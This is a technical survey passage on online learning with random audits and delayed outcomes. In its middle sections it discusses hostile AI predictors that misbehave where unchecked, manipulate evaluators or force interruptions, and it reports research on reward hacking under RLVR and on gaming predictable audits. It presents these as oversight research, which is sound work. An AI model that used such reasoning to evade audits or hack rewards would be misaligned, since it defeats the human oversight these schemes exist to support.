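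If ten forecasters each erred independently on 20% of claims, all ten would be wrong on only about one claim in ten million, so checking only the claims they disagree on would miss little. Experts who learned from similar material are all wrong together much more often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority view of 100 people on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

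The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A learner that audited only disagreements would have missed all 29. It could have found the other 22 items on which every model was wrong, because the models gave different wrong answers to those. On yes-or-no questions, experts who are all wrong always agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all models agree on the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

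Better weights can correct an error that most experts share, as long as at least one expert is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, so a learner that had shifted its weight to that model would have beaten the majority by about six percentage points. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so nearly all the errors were on questions where the models disagreed and an audit could help.

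The results in mathematics are less encouraging. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that none of them solved 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). Any method that picks one of the models' answers, by voting, weighting or otherwise, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the 330 problems.

Choosing more varied experts might seem the obvious remedy. For two models that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

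p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At rates of 10% and 5%, this chance is 0.5% if the errors are independent and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3. It can be as high as 5%, if the better model errs only where the other does. By this formula, a less correlated partner may fail to reduce shared errors if it is also less accurate. In tests that read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different developers reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

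Gorbett and colleagues can prove without audits that models share some errors. They ask each of two models separately about two opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one look just like two models that are right. To find those errors, somebody still has to check an outcome on which all the models agree.

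### What a minimum audit rate can repair

The learner can set a minimum audit rate for all rounds, including the unanimous ones. The term η/3 already has this effect, but its purpose is to complete the regret proof and to stop audited losses from becoming so large that the audit bound fails. It also shrinks as the run gets longer. With ten forecasters, it is 1.4% for 10,000 claims and 0.14% for a million. An insurer that wants to watch for shared errors should therefore choose its own fixed minimum. This doesn't weaken the regret bound, which holds for any audit probability at or above the one in the rule.

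With a minimum checking rate of 3%, the insurer would check about 240 of the 8,000 unanimous claims and find about 12 of the 400 errors. It could then estimate the error rate on these claims at 5%, give or take about three percentage points. The insurer can use this estimate, but not regret, to judge how far to rely on agreement among its forecasters.

A minimum audit rate also protects against a favourite that gets worse. Suppose one forecaster holds all but a ten-thousandth of the weight and begins to miss a new kind of fraud that the others recognise. At the rule's own minimum, the favourite makes about 68 of these errors, on average, by the time the learner first audits one. That audit removes about 95% of the favourite's weight, but the others have so little weight that the favourite still holds 99.8% of the total. Even so, the audit rate for such claims rises by half, and it keeps rising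 with each error found.

When all the forecasters are wrong together, though, finding the errors does not correct the learner, because the 12 audits leave each forecaster's share of the weight unchanged. If the insurer waited for the investigator before paying, it can correct only those 12 decisions, and the other 388 errors remain.

To prevent more of them, the insurer has to add an expert whose predictions differ. If several of the 12 claims involved staged car accidents, it could add a rule that labels every claim with the same signs as fraudulent and otherwise copies one of the forecasters. The experts would then no longer be unanimous on those claims. When the new rule has an eleventh of the total weight, the learner audits about 35% of them, which soon shows whether the rule is right. Adding the eleventh expert raises the regret bound only from 107 to 109. But somebody has to notice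 the pattern first, and a kind of fraud that occurs in only ten of the unanimous claims has a 26% chance of appearing in the audits at all.

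## Random checks on predictors that may be hostile (2015 onwards)

In the earlier games, the opponent was mainly a device for making a guarantee hold on every possible sequence. Around 2015, AI safety researchers began to treat a hostile opponent as a real possibility. They were considering AI systems that predict how a human would judge each decision and act on the prediction. Such a system could make far more decisions than people have time to check. A powerful predictor might contain a hypothesis that is right almost everywhere but deliberately wrong in the few cases where an error does the most damage.

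### Choosing what to check after the decision

Developers usually label a set of examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. This can fail if the cases change over time, or if the system has learned a pattern that held only in the examples. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a remedy in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The system decides each case before a random draw determines whether a human will evaluate the decision. It keeps learning from these evaluations after deployment.

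If the system can't predict the draw, the draw is independent of the decision. So for every decision, given everything that happened before it,

P(error | audited) = P(error | not audited).

Even a hostile system cannot misbehave only on unchecked cases, because it has to decide before anyone knows whether a human will check. Computers produce random numbers that are very hard to predict but not truly random, so Christiano guarantees only that the system's behavior on checked and unchecked cases cannot differ noticeably. A system that does well on the checked cases must then do well on the others too. Inverse-probability weighting also relies on the choice of which cases to check being independent of the system's decisions.

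The guarantee covers only what the system does before the draw. If the system can detect that an evaluation has begun, it can behave differently from that point on. Christiano thought the scheme was close to existing practice and stricter than most applications need. He wanted to know whether an efficient and almost perfectly robust method existed for the extreme cases.

Because evaluations are rare, each one can be very thorough. If a human evaluates one decision in 1,000 and spends ten hours on it, that averages 36 seconds per decision. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano suggests that the evaluator could use other AI systems to look for flaws, or wait to see whether a building collapses before scoring its design. A long wait gives the system more opportunity to interfere with the evaluator, so he proposes a payoff close to the maximum for honest work and a very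 low one for detected manipulation. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1, and the system gets 0.9 for honest work, 1 for successful manipulation and −1 for detected manipulation. Manipulation then has a higher expected payoff than honest work only if its chance of success is above 95%.

### One bad answer in 100,000

Random checks are slow to find rare errors. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano imagines a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, while a human has time to answer only one of them for comparison. A single bad answer ruins the day. He assumes that on the questions used for training, the system's total loss is at most 10 bits above that of a predictor that is good enough. (One extra bit means giving the human's actual answer half the probability that the good predictor gave it.)

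A bad day contains at least one bit of extra loss somewhere among its 100,000 questions. A randomly chosen question picks up 1/100,000 of that on average, so the 10 bits can last for

10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000

bad days, or about 2,700 years.

The human can do much better by answering the question on which the system's hypotheses disagree most. This limits the number of bad days to 1,000 if hypotheses with at least a thousandth of the total weight are about as good as the good predictor. Christiano doubted that any strategy could improve on this in the worst case, where many equally likely hypotheses each make one odd prediction of their own, so a check rules out very few of them.

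This method needs an explicit list of hypotheses, which a neural network doesn't provide. The useful questions to check are those on which the network does worse than the good predictor. The network's own estimates of its error are a poor guide to these, because they will also be high for questions such as a coin toss, where the good predictor also does badly and a check teaches the network nothing. Christiano saw no clear way to find the useful questions from the network's predictions and left this as an open problem.

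### Asking only when trusted predictors disagree

Searching for disagreements is also dangerous because a hostile predictor could disagree on purpose about a strange question that harms the human who reads it. Jessica Taylor, who also worked on AI safety, raised this objection and proposed a safer version in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. She assumes that one of the N predictors is good and that the others may be arbitrarily bad.

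The system answers each question before it sees the next. If the predictors that have scored well so far roughly agree, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, gives the human's answer, and scores every predictor against it. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions to the human need not grow much faster than N. With yes-or-no answers and a predictor that never errs, this is the 1997 game, in which N − 1 audits are enough. She wrote that she started on the problem before finding the existing research on when a learner should ask for labels.

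A hostile predictor can no longer show the human a question it designed. It can only wait for a suitable question to come up naturally, and Taylor argues that such a question is unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system is sound.

A hostile predictor can still choose when to disagree. With ten predictors, nine hostile ones could force up to nine interruptions at the worst moments, such as when a vehicle has to brake. Christiano had described this as a general weakness of counterfactual oversight. Taylor's partial answer is to search ahead for questions that are likely to come up and cause disagreement, and to ask the human about them early. The search must be deliberately weak. It should try only a modest number of questions and should not inspect the predictors' inner workings, because hostile predictors could otherwise steer it towards a harmful question.

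### Errors that nobody can undo

The guarantee for random checks and the regret bounds are both about averages. Suppose a predictor begins to make a new kind of error, and a human audits 1% of its decisions at random. By the same arithmetic as in the 1997 game, the predictor makes an average of 100 errors, up to and including the first one the audit catches. The chance that the first 100 errors all go unnoticed is 37%, and the chance of catching at least one reaches 95% only after 299 errors.

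If each error costs an insurer £50, the average cost before detection is £5,000, which a large insurer can easily afford. But if a single error can destroy a power station, the audits are almost useless, because there is a 99% chance that nobody checks the fatal decision. Raising the audit rate to 10% would still leave a 90% chance of missing it. Even if someone does check it, the audit helps only if its result arrives before the system acts.

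Low average regret doesn't rule out a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose a learner makes only 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, but each error carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Its average regret is one error per hundred rounds, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

### Asking a mentor before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that must avoid such errors from the start. In each round it sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who tells it what to do. Let μ(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The learner's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these values, and its regret is

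(product of μ for the mentor's actions) − (product of μ for the learner's actions).

As T grows, this total regret and the share of rounds on which the learner asks for help should both approach zero. The learner never observes μ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

Asking for help isn't enough by itself, because the learner must infer something about situations in which it didn't ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. Taking the action that the mentor would choose in situation x′ when the actual situation is x may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

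L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know.

Even with this assumption, the task is impossible in general. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With L = 1, the wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times gets advice in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of survival is about exp(−450,000 / 40,000), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which a learner asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches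 1.

The learner therefore also needs to know a limited collection of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues measure the collection's size by either its Littlestone dimension or its VC dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when one policy in the collection is perfect. If this number is finite, an opponent may choose the situations. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must be random enough that an opponent can't concentrate them too heavily on a few points.

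The algorithm has two parts.

1. It runs exponential weights with random audits on a finite set of policies that approximates the collection. Each audit is a question to the mentor.
2. Before carrying out the action of the policy it has drawn, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks.

The random questions limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity test limits the damage from each departure. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, one of them is the mentor's, and the learner asks at random on 10% of rounds. A bound that Russo and colleagues proved for exponential weights with random queries then limits the average number of departures to 2 ln 1,000 / 0.1², or about 1,382, however long the run. If the similarity test keeps the added risk of each departure below 1 in 100,000, the total added risk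 is at most about 1.4%.

To make both regret and the share of questions approach zero, the learner asks random questions less often and applies a stricter similarity test as the number of rounds, T, grows. If d numbers describe each situation, regret is of order T^(−1/(2d+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4d+1)/(4d+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. For a million rounds and d = 1, that gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With d = 10, regret is about 0.52, and the learner asks on 72% of rounds. Safe learning is therefore possible in principle, but in a realistic number of dimensions the guarantee is weak and the learner depends heavily on the mentor.

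The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor and of the similarity measure. If the mentor causes a catastrophe, the learner may cause one too, even with low regret. If two situations look alike but require opposite actions, the learner may confidently take the wrong action.

### Audits as a deterrent

In all these models, audits gather information, and the experts gain nothing from avoiding them. But a person or an AI system that wants a reward may behave better because it might be audited. The audits must still be random, for the same reason that fixed schedules failed in the 1997 game. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work for pay, predictable audits are "equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent".

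Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how often to audit people who know the audit rates and lie whenever it pays. Each person has a true type and reports a type, which determines the payment. An audit always reveals a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. For someone entitled to a small payment, claiming a larger one is unprofitable if

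audit rate > (larger payment − smaller payment) / penalty.

Their example fits an insurer well. Half the claimants have minor damage worth 1 and half have major damage worth 2. The penalty for falsely claiming major damage is 4, so claimants with minor damage all lie if the audit rate is below 1/4 and all tell the truth if it is above 1/4. Each audit costs the insurer 1, and it values a truthful minor claim at 3, a truthful major claim at 4 and a false claim at 0. At exactly 1/4, claimants with minor damage are indifferent, and if they all lie the insurer gains only 0.25 per claimant. Just above 1/4, it gains almost 1.875. No rate is exactly optimal, because the insurer can always do slightly better by moving closer to 1/4 from above.

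If the penalty doubles to 8, an audit rate just above 1/8 is enough, and the insurer spends half as much on audits. Das and colleagues prove that in their model a higher penalty never makes the insurer worse off. This result depends on the assumption that audits are always right, so honest claimants never pay the penalty.

Deterring lies requires auditing a fixed share of claims, whereas finding a good expert requires a number of audits that hardly depends on the length of the run. A fixed audit budget can therefore stop deterring lies as more people lie. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claimants, half of them with major damage, a budget of 2,000 audits, and a penalty of four times the gain from lying. If everyone is honest, the insurer can audit 40% of the 5,000 major claims, and lying doesn't pay. If everyone claims major damage, the same budget covers only 20% of claims, and lying pays for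 each person with minor damage. Either situation persists once established. With a budget of 300 audits, the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain from lying to rule out the second.

With more than two kinds of claim, the insurer should audit the larger ones more often. If the possible payments are 1, 2 and 3 and every penalty is 4, it has to audit slightly more than 25% of claims for 2 and slightly more than 50% of claims for 3. With K kinds of claim, Das and colleagues show that the insurer needs to compare only about K² such audit plans.

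An insurer that doesn't know how common each kind of damage is can learn which plan works best, even if the mix changes every week. It treats each plan as an expert and runs EXP3, a version of exponential weights for a learner that sees only the result of the option it chose. Each week it draws a plan and announces the audit rates. The claimants respond in the way that is worst for it, and it updates the weights using inverse-probability weighting. Over T weeks with n claimants each, its regret compared with the best fixed plan is at most of order

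n√(TK² ln K).

For two kinds of claim and 1,000 weeks, leaving out constants, this comes to about 0.05 per claimant per week.

To reach this bound, the insurer halves its safety margin above the threshold every week, so after 20 weeks the margin is about a millionth of its original size. This works for claimants who know the exact audit rates and calculate perfectly, but a margin that small would hardly be reliable with real people.

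### An auditor with incentives of its own

Das and colleagues let the insurer commit to an audit rate. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, consider what happens if the auditor is itself an AI model that training rewards for catching errors. A "solver" model answers questions and gains g from giving a persuasive wrong answer. If the auditor catches it, it loses P. The auditor earns c for each error it catches, and pays a for every audit and a further f for a false alarm. At the equilibrium of this game,

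audit rate = g / P, and

share of good answers = (c − a) / (c + f).

Suppose g = 1, P = 4, c = 1, a = 0.1 and f = 0.2. The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and 75% of answers are good. If the designers double the solver's penalty, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but the share of good answers stays at 75%. The higher penalty makes errors rarer at first, so the auditor gains less from checking and checks less often, which makes errors less risky for the solver again. To get better answers, the designers have to change the auditor's rewards. Training may not settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both models' rewards throughout.

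They also propose a way to stop a lazy or dishonest auditor from hiding errors. The auditor flags suspected errors, and a judge, such as a human, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The random draw comes after the answer and the flag, and neither model can see it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor did not flag, both models can lose reward.

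Suppose the solver gives 10,000 answers, the auditor flags 500 of them, and ρ is 2%. The judge reviews the 500 flagged answers and about 190 others. If 400 of the flagged answers and four of the others are wrong, the estimated number of errors is

400 + 4 / 0.02 = 600,

give or take about 100. That is an error rate of 6%, whereas 59% of the answers that the judge saw were wrong. These figures count errors according to the judge, who may also be mistaken.

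Random review gives every wrong answer some chance of exposure, but that chance may be too small to deter the solver. In this example, the auditor flags two thirds of the wrong answers. With a perfect judge, the penalty P then has to exceed about 1.5 times the gain g, compared with 50 times g if the auditor flagged nothing. With an imperfect judge, an auditor that flags good answers more often than bad ones can make bad answers the safer choice.

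Agarwal and colleagues took their measurements in a simpler set-up, in which tests reveal whether each program is correct. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs or abstained, and another model tried to write a test that would make each program fail. The outer part of the training chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples during training. They ended at about 60% when the rewards were fixed or when only the model that wrote programs was trained.

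On 400 new programming tasks, the share of wrong programs was 56.8% for the model trained with changing rewards, compared with 84.0% for the model trained with the simplest fixed reward. However, the model trained with changing rewards also solved fewer tasks, because it abstained much more often. Each method had only one training run, so luck could account for part of the differences.

### Strong checks during training

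In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewards often come from a quick automatic check, such as a few software tests. A model can learn to pass the check without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the check alone cannot reveal whether it is accepting wrong answers. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The check gives the same rewards in both, so the training records look the same, and no monitor limited to these records can tell the two worlds apart. No adjustment based on the records is certain to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. Audits that reveal which accepted answers are correct remove this obstacle, as long as the correction is stronger than the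 pressure from the check's rewards. In an experiment with a language model, the check's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial audits reversed this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to divide a limited number of such audits. They use a training method called GRPO, which has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In one of their settings, an answer that passes the basic check gets a reward of 3.5, and a well-formed answer that fails gets 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks that pass the check and 12 well-formed answers that fail. The average reward is 1.25, so each hack scores 2.25 above it, and training makes hacking more likely.

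If a strong check exposes all four hacks and lowers their reward to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead give each exposed hack −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. Each hack is then 2.25 below the new average, so training pushes against hacking exactly as strongly as it would have pushed towards it if the hacks had gone undetected.

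Random audits with this penalty are too weak unless they cover about half of the answers that pass. If they cover a third of the groups in which every pass is a hack, training pushes against hacking in those groups but towards it in the other two thirds, so the net push is still towards hacking. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups in order, starting with those in which the fewest answers passed. Auditing a lone hack reverses a much larger push because, after the scaling that GRPO often applies, a single hack among 15 failures is 3.75 above the group average, while each of eight hacks among eight failures is only 0.97 above it.

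A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on programming problems, starting at a point where about a quarter of its answers were hacks. The strong checks covered a third of the answers that passed. The table shows the share of hacks in the last ten of 40 training steps.

| Answers chosen for the strong check | Share of hacks |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
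| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near 0% |

Each range covers three training runs. The last method also used about half as many checks as the random ones, because the budget was a share of the passing answers, which became fewer as hacking disappeared. Both the order and the penalty were necessary. In a variant that always checked the eight groups with the fewest passes, treating exposed hacks as ordinary failures left hacking at 46%, compared with 0.04% under the stronger penalty. A budget of a fifth of the passing answers was large enough, but with a tenth, hacking remained at 40% and 45% in two runs.

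Inverse-probability weighting can also make random audits work, by enlarging the correction for each exposed hack. In a second setting, where the model solves arithmetic puzzles and audits cover 28% of passing answers, an exposed hack gets a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. This weighting matches a full audit on average and reduced hacking to below 1%. But over three runs, the resulting models' solve rates on new puzzles were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than those of models trained with the ordered checks. Auditing every passing answer came within about two points of the ordered checks, so Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the random variation from auditing only some answers.

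They assume that the strong check is always right, and they tested only small models over short training runs. Their selection rule is also predictable, so the hacks it finds are weak evidence of how many remain in the groups it skips. When they treated exposed hacks as ordinary failures, hacking spread into the groups that the rule rarely checks. The share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed rose from about half to over 80%. With the stronger penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread this way.

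## Outcomes that arrive very late or never (2016)

Nobody can check a forecast about the year 2100 on demand, the way an auditor can look into any decision. The learner has to use whichever outcomes arrive, in whatever order. Unlike in apple tasting, its answers don't affect which outcomes it sees.

### Delays that stay short

Suppose the outcome of each insurance claim arrives only after the learner has answered the next 99 claims. One remedy is to run 100 separate learners and give them the claims in turn, so that each receives the outcome of its last claim before it answers another. With ten forecasters and 10,000 claims, each learner answers 100 claims and has a regret of at most about 10.7, so the total regret is at most 1,073, ten times the bound without delays. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) credits the first analysis of a fixed delay to Weinberger and Ordentlich,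 in 2002.

Delays that vary need no special method either. In *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, Quanrud and Khashabi let two standard algorithms update whenever an outcome arrived. The algorithms' regret is of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If each of 10,000 outcomes takes 100 rounds to arrive, D is a million and √D is 1,000.

The √D bound stops being useful if delays grow in proportion to the round number. The total delay D then grows like T², so √D grows like T, which is no better than following an arbitrary expert. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2025) notes that no learner can avoid regret proportional to T when the total delay is this large.

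### Predicting computations too large to run

Delays do grow like this in one natural problem. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, wanted to predict the results of computations that need too much computing power to run. An example is predicting where a ball ends up in a huge physics simulation after watching many small ones. A learner could practise by predicting medium-sized simulations from small ones, and then move on to larger ones. But the larger the computation, the longer the learner waits for its result.

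Some of these questions are easy to forecast well. If the question is whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7, a good learner computes the digit when it can and otherwise gives a probability of about 10%. Other questions may never be answered. A program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow or run forever, and the learner may never find out which, however long it waits.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' model, the environment draws the outcomes at random, so each prediction has a correct probability. Each new observation reveals a finite number of outcomes, possibly none. Experts may abstain from predicting. An expert is called optimal if its predictions have the lowest possible expected loss, given everything seen so far, and if the outcome of every round it predicts is eventually revealed.

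### A gambler who keeps overtaking the honest expert

A counterexample in the paper shows that an optimal expert need not have low regret, even in the long run. A fair coin decides the outcome of the first round, a second coin decides all of the next ten rounds, a third decides the next hundred, and so on. The experts must make all their predictions about a coin before anyone sees how it landed. Each expert states a probability of heads, p, and the loss is (1 − p)² for heads and p² for tails.

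The honest expert always says 50% and loses 0.25 per round, which is the lowest possible expected loss. The gambler always says 100%, so it loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails, or 0.5 on average. The table shows one possible run.

| Coin | Rounds it decides | Result | Honest expert's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Heads | 2.75 | 1 |
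| 3 | 100 | Heads | 27.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Tails | 277.75 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 10,000 | Heads | 2,777.75 | 1,001 |
| 6 | 100,000 | Tails | 27,777.75 | 101,001 |

Each coin decides at least 90% of the rounds so far, so the latest coin alone determines who is ahead. If that coin lands heads, the gambler wins back all earlier losses. The gambler has a 50% chance of being ahead after any given coin, however long the run.

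A learner that weights the experts by their total loss will give the gambler too much weight because of this luck. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gambler has 14.5 times the honest expert's weight after the third coin, so the learner's weighted average is a 97% chance of heads in each of the next 1,000 rounds. When the fourth coin lands tails, the learner loses about 937 over those rounds, while the honest expert loses 250.

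No weighting can bring average regret down to zero if there is a second gambler who always says 0%. The learner predicts each coin before seeing it, so there is at least an even chance that the coin lands on a side to which the learner gave an average probability of 50% or less. The learner then loses at least 0.25 per round on that coin, for a total of at least 22.5% of the number of rounds so far. The gambler who called the coin correctly has lost at most 10%. The learner's regret is then at least 12.5% of all rounds so far, and this keeps happening however long it has been learning.

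The honest expert has high regret too. One of the two gamblers is always right about the latest coin, so after every coin the honest expert's regret is at least 15% of all rounds, even though its predictions could not be improved. Regret, the measure of a good learner until now, therefore cannot be used to identify the best expert here.

Something like this example could arise in practice. A large simulation might contain thousands of copies of the same chaotic component, all behaving in the same unpredictable way. An expert who makes an extreme guess about that component gets thousands of rounds right or wrong at once.

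### Why a falling learning rate does not help

The obvious repair is to give later rounds less weight. If the loss in round n has a weight proportional to 1/n, every coin after the first few has about the same total weight, because the sum of 1/n from any round to one ten times later is about ln 10. The gambler then gains 0.25 times a coin's weight when it lands heads and loses 0.75 times that weight when it lands tails, and so falls steadily behind.

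But this works only because the schedule fits these particular coins. Suppose the kth coin instead decides 10^(10^k) rounds. Each coin's total weight is then again about ten times the previous coin's, and the problem with the gambler returns. Weights of 1/(n ln n) would handle these new coins but fail on still longer runs. If a schedule's weights add up to infinity, one can always make each coin decide enough rounds to outweigh all the earlier ones. If the sum is finite, the learner can never overturn an early run of luck. Garrabrant and colleagues object that choosing a schedule to suit the environment comes close to telling the learner in advance which expert is right.

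### Counting each coin once

The gambler profits from placing thousands of bets on one coin before any of them is settled. Together, those bets give no more information than a single one. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), therefore compares two experts as follows.

1. It finds a round on which both make a prediction and the two predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
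2. It ignores all further rounds until the outcome of that round arrives.
3. It adds the difference between the two losses to a running score, and looks for the next disagreement.

In the coin example, this uses at most one round per coin. The honest expert loses 0.25 each time, and the gambler loses 0.5 on average. No later bet can make up for all the earlier ones. The table shows the gambler's chance of being ahead. It leaves out EvOp's small corrections to the scores.

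| Coins so far | Rounds so far | Ahead on total loss | Ahead on one round per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,111 | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 50% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 50% | 0.6% |

EvOp makes such comparisons between all pairs of experts, at ever finer tolerances. It scores each expert by its worst result against any other expert, and copies the expert with the best score. Experts further down the list start at a disadvantage, which allows the list to be infinite.

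The theorem is that if some expert is optimal on a series of rounds, the gap between EvOp's loss and that expert's loss on those rounds shrinks to zero with probability 1, even if the expert abstains on all other rounds. So if questions about the digits of π alternate with hopeless ones, EvOp can still learn to follow an expert who answers only the first kind. The proof relies on each outcome arriving before the next comparison starts. A rival's lucky results therefore can't all come from one event, and the chance that it ever gets λ ahead of the optimal expert falls exponentially with λ. An expert that keeps disagreeing with the optimal one by some fixed margin falls behind without limit.

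The guarantee requires an optimal expert, which is a strong assumption. If none of the ten fraud forecasters ever states exactly the right probabilities, the theorem guarantees nothing, not even that EvOp will settle on the best of the ten. Garrabrant and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

It is also extremely slow. Each comparison can start only after the previous one finishes, so with the coins, each one takes about ten times as many rounds as all the earlier ones together. If the outcome of round n arrived only in round 10ⁿ, the first comparison could start in round 1, the second in round 10, the third in round 10¹⁰, and the fourth in round 10^(10¹⁰). Their general bound has this form, with the delay function applied repeatedly, and they write that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". If an outcome never arrives, the comparison never finishes, which is why an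 optimal expert may only predict outcomes that eventually arrive.

*Logical Induction* (2016) applied the idea to mathematical facts, which are not random. It treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its version of the coin example has groups of 1, 10, 100 and more claims, where a remote digit of π settles all the claims in a group. A reasoner who assigns 50% to every claim looks terribly calibrated after a billion true claims in a row, even though 50% is the right answer. The market's prices for these claims approach 50% if no efficient method can predict the digits. As with EvOp, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

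### Outcomes that go missing

If only a few outcomes are extremely late, the learner can ignore them. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, study a learner that sees only the loss of the action it took. Their method skips every round whose delay exceeds a threshold, and each skipped round adds at most 1 to the regret. Skipping 100 of 10,000 rounds therefore adds at most 100 to the regret, or 0.01 per round on average. This argument does not help with the coins, where nearly all the outcomes are late.

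The learner may also be unable to wait for every outcome. An insurer can keep only so many files open, and it never learns the outcome of a claim whose file it has closed. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that if the learner knows each delay in advance, following on the order of ln T open cases at a time is enough to match, up to logarithmic factors, the regret of a learner that follows them all. For 10,000 claims, ln T is about 9. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) gets a similar result without advance knowledge of the delays, by choosing at random which cases to follow and applying inverse-probability weighting.

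In both papers the learner decides which outcomes it won't see. It is worse off when the outcomes themselves affect which ones go missing. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) compares the cases where they do and don't, for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options such as medical treatments. If each result arrives with probability p, whether it is good or bad, regret grows only by a factor of about 1/p. But if arrival depends on the result, as when some side effects take longer than others to appear, the results that have arrived may make a bad treatment look better than it is.

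In one simulation by Lancewicki and colleagues, good results of the best option and bad results of the others came 5,000 rounds late. A standard method, which drops an option once it looks clearly worse than another, dropped the best one and never recovered. Lancewicki and colleagues therefore count every missing result twice, once as the best possible and once as the worst possible. Their method drops an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case. They also construct two situations that have different best options but look identical until the late results arrive, so some such caution seems unavoidable.

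### When the easy questions resolve first

The same thing can happen to a learner that sees how every expert did on each resolved question. Suppose expert A is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while expert B is right on 90% and 80%. Half of all questions are easy, but easy questions resolve sooner, so they make up 90% of resolved questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Resolved questions | All questions |
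|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Expert B | 90% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

B is better overall, although A looks better on the resolved questions. If there are 10,000 questions in all, a learner that follows A makes 750 more errors than one that follows B. More data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in its mistake, because A has made 25 fewer errors than B after 1,000 resolved questions and 125 fewer after 5,000.

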